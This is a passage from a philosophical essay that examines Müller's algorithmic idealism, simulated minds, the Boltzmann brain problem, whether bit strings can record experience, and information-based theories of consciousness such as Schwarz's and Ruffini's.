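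In a closed simulation, a very simple simulated person is a probabilistic zombie. As the person's state becomes more complex, their first-person chances approach those in the simulation, but Müller denies that the computer causes this. The program for the simulated world has the same weight in the universal prior whether or not anyone runs it, so running it only displays that world. Switching off the computer therefore leaves the inhabitants' futures essentially unchanged. The patient doesn't have to pay the company to keep the simulation running, and might not have needed to pay for it at all.

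Müller compares running a closed simulation in which people suffer to watching a war documentary, which doesn't harm the soldiers in it. In an open simulation, the best explanation of a person's state eventually includes the outside world, so the programmers' actions affect what that person is likely to experience, and cruelty becomes wrong. He advises against communicating with people in a simulation, and says to treat them well if you do.

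The first half of this is not a safe basis for action, because it depends on the claim that self states change without anything physical to realise them. Realists deny that claim, and if it is false, a simulation thought only to display suffering could be causing it. The first half also implies that a closed simulation full of happy people would do no good. It is unclear which simulations count as closed, since Müller allows that one with a small amount of intervention may still qualify.

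Müller gives a similar answer to the simulation argument, which holds that advanced civilisations will run so many simulations that most minds will be in one, so each of us should assume that we are too. *Algorithmic Idealism* accepts that minds can be simulated but denies that you can work out your chance of being simulated by counting minds. Müller asks instead whether you will soon have an experience that reveals a simulation, such as seeing the Moon replaced by a laughing creature that says it made you. Universal induction makes this unlikely, however many simulations there are. If you never have such an experience, he sees no difference between living in an unsimulated world and living in a perfect closed simulation of one.

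### Brains made by chance

Cosmologists have a version of the same problem that doesn't need any advanced civilisations. The physicist Sean Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, traces it to Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in 1896 that the universe as a whole might be in thermal equilibrium, a state of maximum disorder. The random motion of particles would occasionally produce an orderly region, and we might live in one. The probability of such a fluctuation falls exponentially with the drop in entropy, or disorder, that it requires:

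probability ∝ e^(−Δ*S*).

Small fluctuations are therefore far more common than large ones. Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931 that a universe of this kind should be as disorganised as the existence of mathematical physicists allows. A physicist could exist with far less order than a galaxy contains. The smallest fluctuation that produces an observer would be a lone brain that forms by chance, with memories of a life it never had, and soon falls apart. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain.

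Carroll estimates that making the smallest working brain in the cold, empty space of the far future requires an entropy drop of about 10⁶⁶. He compares two universes, each the size of our observable universe.

| | Short-lived universe | Long-lived universe |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime in seconds | 10¹⁸ | e^(10¹²²) |
| Ordinary observers | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ |
| Boltzmann brains | almost certainly none | about e^(10¹²²) |

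The numbers are so extreme that it hardly matters how we define a brain, but it does matter whether the universe lasts long enough and whether it really fluctuates. The standard cosmological model may meet both conditions, because it describes a universe that expands for ever and never quite cools to absolute zero. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space would settle into a quantum state in which nothing happens, so no brains would form, but other physicists dispute this.

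You can't rule out being a Boltzmann brain by pointing to your arms and legs or the office you are sitting in, because random motion can also produce a body and an office, and in a long enough time it will. Checking again that the room is still there doesn't help, since most observers who remember having just checked would also be fluctuations. In *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains* (2024), the philosopher Adam Elga follows another philosopher, Dogramaci, in dividing the resulting argument into two steps. First, science gives us reason to think that nearly all the beings with your exact experiences and apparent memories are Boltzmann brains. Second, a principle of indifference requires you to give each of these beings the same probability of being you. If there are 10⁹⁰ Boltzmann brains among them and one ordinary person, you should be almost certain that you are a Boltzmann brain.

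Carroll thinks it would be cheating to choose a Srednicki–Hartle distribution that excludes the Boltzmann brains, because the choice depends on a fact about observers that none of them can check.

### A belief that undermines itself

Carroll's own objection is that nobody could have good reason to accept the conclusion. You reached it using physics that you remember learning. If you are a Boltzmann brain, those memories formed by chance, and you have no reason to trust the physics or the argument. Carroll calls theories with this defect "cognitively unstable", borrowing the term from the philosopher David Albert. He recommends giving them a prior probability of zero, or very close to it, though he doesn't claim that they must be false.

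*Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) identifies a similar contradiction. Every known process that gives us reliable memories depends on the second law of thermodynamics, under which entropy almost never decreases. The Boltzmann brain hypothesis denies that this law held in our past. The argument therefore refutes its own premises, which again doesn't show that its conclusion is false. *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017) accepts that these theories are unstable but argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject them.

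Elga shows that Carroll's rule has odd consequences if we extend it to other deluded minds. Suppose we could build a machine that creates vast numbers of deceived simulated people if anyone starts a nuclear war. If we have ruled out in advance that such people will exist, we must conclude, implausibly, either that every attempt to build the machine will mysteriously fail or that building it will prevent nuclear war.

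He also shows that evidence can support a conclusion that discredits the evidence. In one example, an imaginary drug called Labelscramble makes people see random text on pill bottles. You take an unmarked pill, then look at the bottle, and it seems to read "Labelscramble". If you know that you read labels perfectly without the drug, you can be certain that you took it, because otherwise you would have read the true name of some other pill. You can conclude this without trusting your reading, as long as you know when such a reading could occur.

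The cosmological case is less clear-cut, since many other things could have gone wrong with our reasoning. Elga agrees that we shouldn't become confident that we are Boltzmann brains, but he denies that we can therefore go on believing in a universe full of them as before. The reasonable response may be to suspect a mistake somewhere in the science or the argument without knowing what it is. This seems better than Carroll's rule, because it treats the instability as a sign of a mistake instead of forbidding a hypothesis that could be true.

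### Compressible futures

Müller's answer is more radical. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024), which he wrote with C. L. Jones, still treats cognitive instability as a threat to theories with too many Boltzmann brains. His own theory avoids the counting that this threat depends on. Since a self state isn't located in any brain, he rejects the question of whether you are the ordinary person or one of the 10⁹⁰ copies. He asks instead whether your next experiences will be ordinary or the strange ones of a brain surrounded by chaos.

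Simple counting would make chaos 10⁹⁰ times as likely. But your first-person chances depend only on your self state *x*, so the brains can affect them only if some program finds such a brain and prints its future. Müller considers two such programs. The first searches the universe for any growing record that has formed by chance. It is short, but the record it finds is almost never *x*. A larger universe would contain more copies of *x*, but also proportionally more of the other random records. The second program searches for *x* specifically, but it has to include a complete description of *x*. Both contribute far less to your chances than a program that runs the laws of physics and finds a person on a planet. Hutter's counting string and Finney's crystal fail for the same reason.

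McQueen and Müller summarise the result by saying that ordinary futures are more compressible than disordered ones. This is true of individual futures, but there are so many disordered ones that their combined probability could still be large. Each record of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, yet one of them is certain to occur. We therefore need the total weight of all the programs that follow ordinary physics up to this moment and print noise afterwards. These programs need not be very long, because they require only an instruction to switch to random bits at a certain step. If that instruction takes 60 bits, the odds against chaos starting now are about 10¹⁸ to one.

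Those odds are excellent, and they don't depend on how many Boltzmann brains exist. But a universal machine with a very short code for the switch would reverse them, so by Müller's own standard a claim about the next few seconds of one finite self state isn't a prediction of his theory. He compares this to approximations in quantum field theory that work when a certain quantity is "small", a word physicists use successfully without defining it exactly. That fairly describes how people use the universal prior, but the claim that Boltzmann brains are irrelevant then depends on a reasonable choice of machine as well as on the postulates.

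Carroll would reject or modify any theory in which Boltzmann brains dominate, whereas Müller thinks their number is no evidence against a theory. If Müller is right, cosmologists can no longer use Boltzmann brains to rule out theories.

### What a Boltzmann brain contains

McQueen objects that a Boltzmann brain's self state may differ from that of someone living an ordinary life, so its disintegration may not be a surprise. A self state has to include more than conscious experience, because otherwise nothing in a dreamless sleeper's self state would make waking up likely. Müller's own example of the insect at the edge of a table relies on information in the insect's nervous system that the insect is not aware of. Similarly, the outer layers of a Boltzmann brain's cortex might already register the chaos around it, and disintegration would then have a high first-person chance of coming next.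 Müller could define the self state to exclude this information, but McQueen thinks that would be an arbitrary way to save the theory.

Müller replies with a fact about entropy. For any system with two parts, *A* and *B*,

*S*(*AB*) ≤ *S*(*A*) + *S*(*B*),

and the difference between the two sides measures how much information each part contains about the other. Two independent fair coins have one bit of entropy each and two bits together, so neither tells us anything about the other. If someone always turns the second coin to match the first, the pair has only one bit, and each coin reveals the other. A system with as much entropy as possible must be like the independent coins.

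Nearly all Boltzmann brains that realise a given self state are in surroundings that are as disordered as possible. Such a brain therefore contains almost no information about its surroundings, in either its conscious or its unconscious parts. Carroll makes the same point about a camera. If one formed by chance with a photograph of a birthday party in its memory, there would almost certainly have been no party. An ordinary brain contains a lot of information about the planet around it, and Müller suggests that this could even define the difference between ordinary brains and Boltzmann brains.

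This answer works well for any particular self state that shows no sign of chaos, but less well as a reply to McQueen's further remark that, for all you know, you may be in a state that does show signs of chaos. Müller considers only Boltzmann brains that last long enough to receive more bits, and such a brain will begin to register its surroundings as soon as it receives them.

In response to the exchange, Müller divides a self state into a conscious part *c* and an unconscious part *u*. A self state is "deceiving" if someone who knew only *c* would expect a very different future from someone who knew both parts. A person in a vat who is about to learn the truth is in one. In a "surprisal" state, *c* is usually a good guide to the future, but *u* occasionally has consequences that could not be predicted from *c*, as when the insect falls. Müller accepts that both kinds are possible and says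 that his answer to the Boltzmann brain problem doesn't require deceiving states to be rare.

He also grants that McQueen's argument would succeed if *u* contained enough information about the chaos, and that his earlier publications had not properly discussed how much of a self state is hidden from the person in it. McQueen joins him in concluding that the objections don't require new postulates, and that the reply is enough to show that counting brains doesn't show that you are likely to be one. They agree that the theory still lacks an account of how people should form expectations when they know only *c*.

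That gap matters more than the joint conclusion suggests, because a fluctuation produces no more order than the experience requires. Most Boltzmann brains that share your conscious experience would therefore have a disordered *u*, unlike an ordinary person. If you estimate *u* by counting brains, the indifference argument returns in a new form. An orderly *u* probably wins if you use the universal prior instead, but the two postulates don't require this, because they concern what follows a self state and not which one you are in.

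### Shared laws without shared facts

Suppose Alice's and Bob's chances agree perfectly, as Müller hopes. They toss a fair coin together. The third-person chance that Alice will see Bob see heads is one half, and so is Bob's first-person chance of seeing heads. Alice sees heads, and the Bob in front of her says he sees heads too.

The theorem doesn't connect her result to what happened to Bob from his own point of view. Before the toss, someone in his state was as likely to see tails as heads. If they toss the coin 100 times, the first-person chance that Bob will see the exact sequence Alice sees is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Neither of them could discover a mismatch, because each will always meet a version of the other who agrees. As with Alice's copies, Müller would say there is no further fact about which sequence Bob "really" saw.

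Agreement in the limit therefore gives Alice and Bob the same laws but not the same history. This makes little difference for the sunrise, because the laws make it almost certain for both. It matters a great deal for events that depend on chance, such as who wins an election or whether a friend recovers from an illness. Most of us think such events have one outcome, the same for everyone who was there. External-world realism includes this claim, and the convergence of probabilities doesn't replace it.

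Müller can reply that quantum theory already gives us reason to doubt that all observers share a single set of facts, and many-worlds theorists accept something similar. But in many-worlds, Alice and the Bob she talks to are in the same branch of one physical universe, which contains a record of what they both saw. Müller's theory recovers such a record only as part of the world that summarises Alice's experience, and Bob's experience has its own summary.

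## What an output string leaves out of experience

Müller's theory, like Solomonoff's, starts by representing an observer as a string. A camera's file can hold everything its sensor receives, but when a person looks at a tomato, it also looks red to them, and it is not obvious that any string could contain that experience. It is also unclear which string we should examine, because we can derive several from one person.

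### Three strings for one person

We could record the signals in a person's sensory nerves, as Hutter suggests. We could record all the information in the brain, which is roughly what Müller means by a self state. Or we could try to record only what the person experiences.

Records of sensory input, of experience and of the brain's state can differ a great deal. When experimenters show a different picture to each eye, people usually see one for a few seconds and then the other, back and forth, even though the light reaching their eyes stays the same. A dreamer may see a whole city with closed eyes. A brain also contains much that its owner isn't experiencing, such as a school friend's name that comes to mind only a week later.

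In *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, Leuenberger (2021) argues that the output string should record experience, rather than a short verbal description or nerve signals. A short description would omit most of what you perceive. Nerve signals omit your thoughts and memories, and your brain has already processed them heavily by the time you can use them to make a decision. But Leuenberger includes only those aspects of experience that someone could in principle describe, such as a network of similarities in which orange is closer to red than to blue. He leaves out "the redness of red", which is the part of experience that made us doubt whether a string could record it.

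Each record requires a different observer program:

| Record | What the observer program has to do | What the record omits |
|---|---|---|
| Signals in the sensory nerves | Find the nerves and read their activity | Thoughts, memories and dreams |
| Information in the brain | Find the brain and read everything that affects how it works | Which parts the person experiences |
| Describable experience | Find the brain, read it, and compute the structure of the experience | What red looks like |

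The choice of output string can also determine whether the shortest program contains a world. "I see a red door and a blue door" takes 256 bits at eight bits per character, so a program that prints it is shorter than one that simulates physics. Seventy years of nerve signals, about 10¹⁸ bits by Finney's estimate, are probably long enough to make the simulation shorter. Leuenberger notes that a small animal with very few neurons might have an experience containing less information than a program for the universe. If so, the shortest program for that experience would not contain a universe.

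The same could be true of a single moment of human experience. Finney's comparison, which favoured a real brain, assumed gigabytes of data. That figure describes brain activity, and nobody knows how much of that activity a person experiences. If we notice far less than we think, perhaps a few thousand bits at a time, a direct list of those bits would be shorter than the laws of physics.

### Swapping red and green

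A short instruction can swap the codes for red and green throughout a colour camera's file, and the same instruction can swap them back. The two files therefore have the same description length up to a constant, as with any reversible change of code, and the universal prior's predictions for them differ by at most a fixed factor.

The formalism gives a string a description length, a weight and a set of predictions. Apart from the constant, none of these depends on which symbol stands for which colour. So if two experiences differ only in how they feel, and relabelling the symbols turns the record of one into the record of the other, the formalism does not determine which record goes with which feeling.

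Philosophers call a similar problem the inverted spectrum. In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one person's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. The two people would still agree on the names of colours, because they learned them by looking at the same flowers.

If we recorded two people's experiences as strings of bits and one string had a 0 where the other had a 1, the people might be seeing different colours, or we might have used different codes. To tell which, we would need to know whether a 0 meant the same experience in both strings, and we could check that only by comparing the experiences directly.

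Müller accepts this limitation. He says that self states need not be conscious and that his theory has to ignore what it feels like to be in one. He compares his theory to computer science, which can measure the information in a digitised painting without deciding what the painting depicts or whether it is beautiful. This is a reasonable way to limit a theory, but it means that his answer to what you will experience next can only be a pattern, and something else has to determine what that pattern is like for you.

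### Is structure enough?

The relabelling argument doesn't show that anyone's spectrum is inverted, or even that it could be. We can give a table's length in metres or in feet, and the numbers differ, but neither leaves out any fact about how long the table is. Structuralists say the same about experience. They hold that red is whatever has red's relations to the other colours, so a record that preserves all the relations leaves nothing out.

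*Is Consciousness Computable?* (2014) gives an example that supports this view, in which a factory uses a detector to sort chocolate- and lavender-scented candles. The detector makes only one distinction, which takes one bit, and might be reacting to a single molecule. A person who recognises the smell of chocolate distinguishes it from perhaps 10,000 other possibilities, which takes about 13.3 bits. The paper draws on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who argues that an experience has its quality only relative to the alternatives. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) finds two other relations that matter in Tononi's theory: how intense an experience is and how its different aspects combine.

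A rich enough structure can rule out simple inversions. If a creature sees only two colours, exchanging them preserves every relation, since their only relation is that they differ. But suppose it sees three colours, with *A* one step from *B*, *B* two steps from *C*, and *A* three steps from *C*. No exchange preserves all three distances, so each colour has its own place in the structure. Human colours are probably more like this. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so someone who saw blue instead of yellow would disagree with the rest of us about which things look light.

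However, a place in a structure doesn't determine what occupies it. Three towns on a straight road, at 0, 1 and 3 kilometres, are the same distances apart as the creature's three colours, but the towns are not an experience of colour. The mathematician Max Newman made a similar objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928. He pointed out that if we know only the structure of a relation, and not which relation it is, we know almost nothing except how many things there are.

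A structuralist can reply that only certain relations count, such as felt similarity or the causal relations in a working brain. This may well be true, but it adds a condition that isn't in the string. A file that lists the distances 1, 2 and 3 is the same file whether it describes towns or colours. So even if structuralists are right, the output string alone doesn't capture experience.

### Laws that connect brains to experience

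Description length might seem to favour functionalism, which identifies a mental state by what it does. If experience is something beyond the workings of the brain, a description of the world needs extra laws to connect brain states with experiences. Laws that take 1,000 bits, for example, would reduce the world's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If experience is part of what brains do, the laws of physics already imply it and no extra laws are needed.

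This argument overlooks that a program has to compute its output. If the string records experience, a functionalist's program must turn brain activity into that record, and so must a dualist's. The functionalist thinks the connection holds by definition and the dualist thinks it is a law of nature, but the instructions for computing it could be identical. If the string records only nerve signals, extra laws about experience do make a program longer, but the comparison then depends on interpreting parts of a program that never affect its output. The odds in favour of the photon have the same weakness.

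Solomonoff induction also doesn't require experience to have a physical source. Suppose you heard a faint tone every seven seconds and nothing in your brain or surroundings caused it. The method would soon predict the tone, because "add a tone every seven seconds" is a short instruction. If your experience closely follows your brain activity, a program that models your brain will predict it better than one that doesn't. That better prediction is evidence of a regular connection between brain activity and experience, which most dualists already accept.

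The argument also confuses functionalism with the claim that experience has effects. Someone could believe that pain makes people cry out without believing that pain is nothing more than whatever has this effect. And I still can't tell from my own string that the connection holds for anyone else.

Weighting experiences by program length may count against functionalism. In Leuenberger's thought experiment, a scientist scans you and runs an accurate simulation of your brain, your body and the room you are in. You and the simulated person talk by video, but neither of you can tell which is the original. Each of you can leave by a red door or a blue door. The original receives a large reward for leaving by the red door, but the copy dies under torture if it does so. If they leave by the blue door, the original stays poor and the copy ends painlessly.

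Leuenberger compares the programs that would produce your experience in each case. To read a biological brain, a program has to recognise moving electric charges. To read the simulation, it must also interpret the currents in a computer as numbers representing the shapes and voltages of neurons. If this takes 20 more bits, you are about a million times as likely to be the original. He thinks the real difference is much larger, so he would choose the red door. He also concludes that a simulated brain on an ordinary computer would be far less conscious than a biological one, even though the two work in the same way.

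It would be reckless to risk torture on this argument. If the data were the words spoken in the video call, the programs that read them from a mouth and from a loudspeaker might differ very little in length. The large difference appears only because Leuenberger chose a record that lies several layers of software away from the computer's circuits. It is also unclear what less consciousness would mean for the copy, which has the same thoughts as the original and is just as sure that it is awake.

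### Why experience seems non-physical

*Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz 2018) approaches experience through a problem about learning. In the standard Bayesian account, an observer learns by becoming certain of some proposition and adjusting all other beliefs to fit. But it is hard to say which proposition a look out of the window makes certain. The proposition can't be that it is raining, because a film crew might be spraying water on the street.

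The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that an experience can change probabilities without making anything certain. For example, a glimpse of a tablecloth in poor light might leave you 60 per cent sure that it is green. Jeffrey never explained what determines the 60 per cent. Carnap told him in 1957 that he had given up a similar idea of his own because he couldn't answer this question. A rule that always sets the probability to the same figure after a given experience would ignore what you already knew. A rule that always raises the probability by the same amount would also fail, since a second look from the same place should hardly change your mind.

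Schwarz considers how to design a robot to deal with this. The robot should take into account how likely each sensory signal is in each situation, but it shouldn't need to know the electrochemistry of its sensors. So he adds a proposition to the robot's list for each possible signal. These propositions can be meaningless tags such as "A" and "B". When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the matching tag and updates its other beliefs. Schwarz calls the tags "imaginary propositions", after imaginary numbers, because they don't have to describe anything in the world.

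Suppose the robot thinks the tablecloth is equally likely to be red, green or blue. It gives tag A a probability of 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. When A arrives,

probability of green = (1/3 × 1/4) / (1/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/8 + 1/3 × 1/8) = 1/2.

If the robot looks again from the same place, it already expects A whatever the colour is, so its beliefs barely change. This answers the question Jeffrey left open.

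The tags work much like the symbols in an observation string, and the probabilities that connect them to the world work like bridge hypotheses. But the robot's memory doesn't need to separate tags from ordinary propositions, so it may seem to the robot that each look reveals, with complete certainty, a fact that no amount of information about matter would have settled in advance. The robot might conclude that physics is incomplete, even if its world is entirely physical. Schwarz suggests that we may be in much the same position.

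He applies this to Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When someone shows her a red chip without naming its colour, she becomes certain of a tag, but she can't work out from her knowledge of physics which brain state goes with it. So she seems to learn something new, although every fact involved is physical.

Schwarz also explains why we don't take wholesale inversions seriously. If feelings were independent of what brain states do, skiing might feel like reading a philosophy paper, or everyone's experience might run two hours late, so that people eating breakfast felt as if they were still asleep. Our feelings would fit our circumstances only by a remarkable coincidence. In Schwarz's model, perception works only if each tag is strong evidence for a narrow range of situations, so an observer has to give such mismatches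 a very low probability from the start. This explains why we dismiss them, but not why they are false. It also doesn't settle Locke's case, because the model works equally well whichever tags two people have.

The model is also incomplete as an account of experience. Red looks more like orange than like blue, but a bare tag doesn't resemble any other tag. Experience can change even when the signals from the eyes stay the same, so Schwarz speculates that the brain settles on a single guess about the scene and then treats that guess as its input.

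Schwarz says his model directly implies nothing about consciousness. Its main achievement is to explain why a physical system might judge that its experiences are not physical. That may be all a physicalist needs, but a dualist can accept the whole explanation and still believe the judgement is true of us, since we could build the robot without knowing whether it felt anything.

### Compression as a theory of consciousness

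Giulio Ruffini's *An algorithmic information theory of consciousness* (2017) takes it as an axiom that "there is consciousness" and tries to explain only why experience has the structure it does. It is concerned with the programs that the observer's own brain runs, whereas Solomonoff induction considers every program that could produce the observer's data.

In *The Algorithmic Agent Perspective and Computational Neuropsychiatry*, Ruffini, Castaldo and colleagues (2024) state the main hypothesis, which is that an agent has structured experience to the extent that it has accurate, wide-ranging models of the world that compress its data well. For example, a model of a cat can replace thousands of separate images with one shape and a few numbers for its position and posture. The agent continually compares its models' predictions with its sensory data, and Ruffini and colleagues suggest that the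 feeling of being present in a real world arises when the two match. In *Structured Dynamics in the Algorithmic Agent*, Ruffini, Castaldo and Vohryzek (2025) argue mathematically that a network that tracks the world must mirror the symmetries in its data.

An agent also has an objective function, which gives each state a number called its valence, from painful to pleasant, and a planner that tries to maximise this number. Relabelling is a problem here too, because an agent that maximises a number behaves exactly like one that minimises its negative. The number alone therefore can't determine which states feel good. We have to look at what the agent seeks and avoids, which brings us back to functionalism.

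The definition of an agent is very broad. *A Gentle Introduction to the Algorithmic Agent and Kolmogorov Theory* says that an ordinary thermostat satisfies it exactly, because it has a model (cold or not cold), a goal and a way to choose between heating and not heating. The hypothesis therefore suggests that even a thermostat has very slight structured experience, which many people will count against the hypothesis.

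Testing the theory is difficult because no program can compute description length in general. Researchers often use Lempel–Ziv complexity instead, which measures how well a simple compression method shortens a recording of brain activity. *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* (2023) reports an experiment inspired by several theories of this kind, including Ruffini's. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 27 people as they slept, woke them repeatedly and asked what they had been experiencing. Complexity fell as sleep became deeper. But within one stage of sleep, complexity before an awakening was no different whether or not the person reported a dream, and it didn't rise with the vividness or diversity of the dreams. The researchers also failed to reproduce their earlier finding that complexity was higher when dreams were more perceptual.

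This is only weak evidence against Ruffini. The comparison included just 10 awakenings with no experience, against 73 with a remembered dream, so it could have missed a modest difference. The complexity of a scalp recording is also a poor measure of how good a brain's models are. Complexity is highest for pure noise, as *Fractal dimension of cortical functional connectivity networks & severity of disorders of consciousness* points out, and a brain that produced only noise could hardly do anything. A simple compression method can't distinguish noise from the digits of π, which a very short program can generate.

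Ruffini, Damiani and colleagues (2023), in *LSD-induced increase of Ising temperature and algorithmic complexity of brain dynamics*, examined brain scans of people who had taken LSD or a placebo. They fitted a physical model in which each brain region is either on or off and a "temperature" measures how disorderly the whole pattern is. According to the review *From microstates to macroscales*, the temperature of the 15 participants' brain activity was about 6.6 per cent higher on LSD. The algorithmic complexity of the activity was also higher.

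Ruffini's theory can accommodate this result, but perhaps too easily. In the 2017 paper, complex brain activity can be a sign that the brain is running good models. In the introductory guide, the extra complexity under psychedelics means that the brain's models temporarily compress less well. If high complexity can indicate either better or worse compression, measuring it doesn't test whether compression produces structured experience. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* proposes the opposite, that consciousness accompanies decompression, in which a brain generates a detailed scene from a compact model.

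The guide proposes a better test, which would measure how compressive, broad and accurate someone's models are and compare the results with how rich they say their experience is. It calls the theory "a research program, not a finished theory". Reports can't settle everything, because two systems might give the same answers to every question while running different programs, and a theory that ties experience to the program could then imply that their experiences differ. *Kolmogorov Theory References (with Abstract Summaries)* lists a 2022 paper that considers how limits on computing resources might help with this problem, known as the unfolding argument.

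In BCOM's *From Third- to First-Person Science*, Ruffini's research group says that a good enough model of an agent would predict the agent's experience as well as its reports. Its working stance, which it regards as unproven, is that experience and mathematics are two inseparable aspects of reality, with mathematics giving experience its form. The group proposes that researchers test predictions about experience on themselves, for example by stimulating their own brains or meditating, and compare results with colleagues who have done the same.

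Colleagues who follow the same procedure and compare results could check whether a model predicts changes that many people notice, such as colours becoming brighter or a pain fading. But they can share their results only in words. If two of them had colour spectra inverted relative to each other, they could still describe what they saw in the same way and agree that the model had predicted it correctly.
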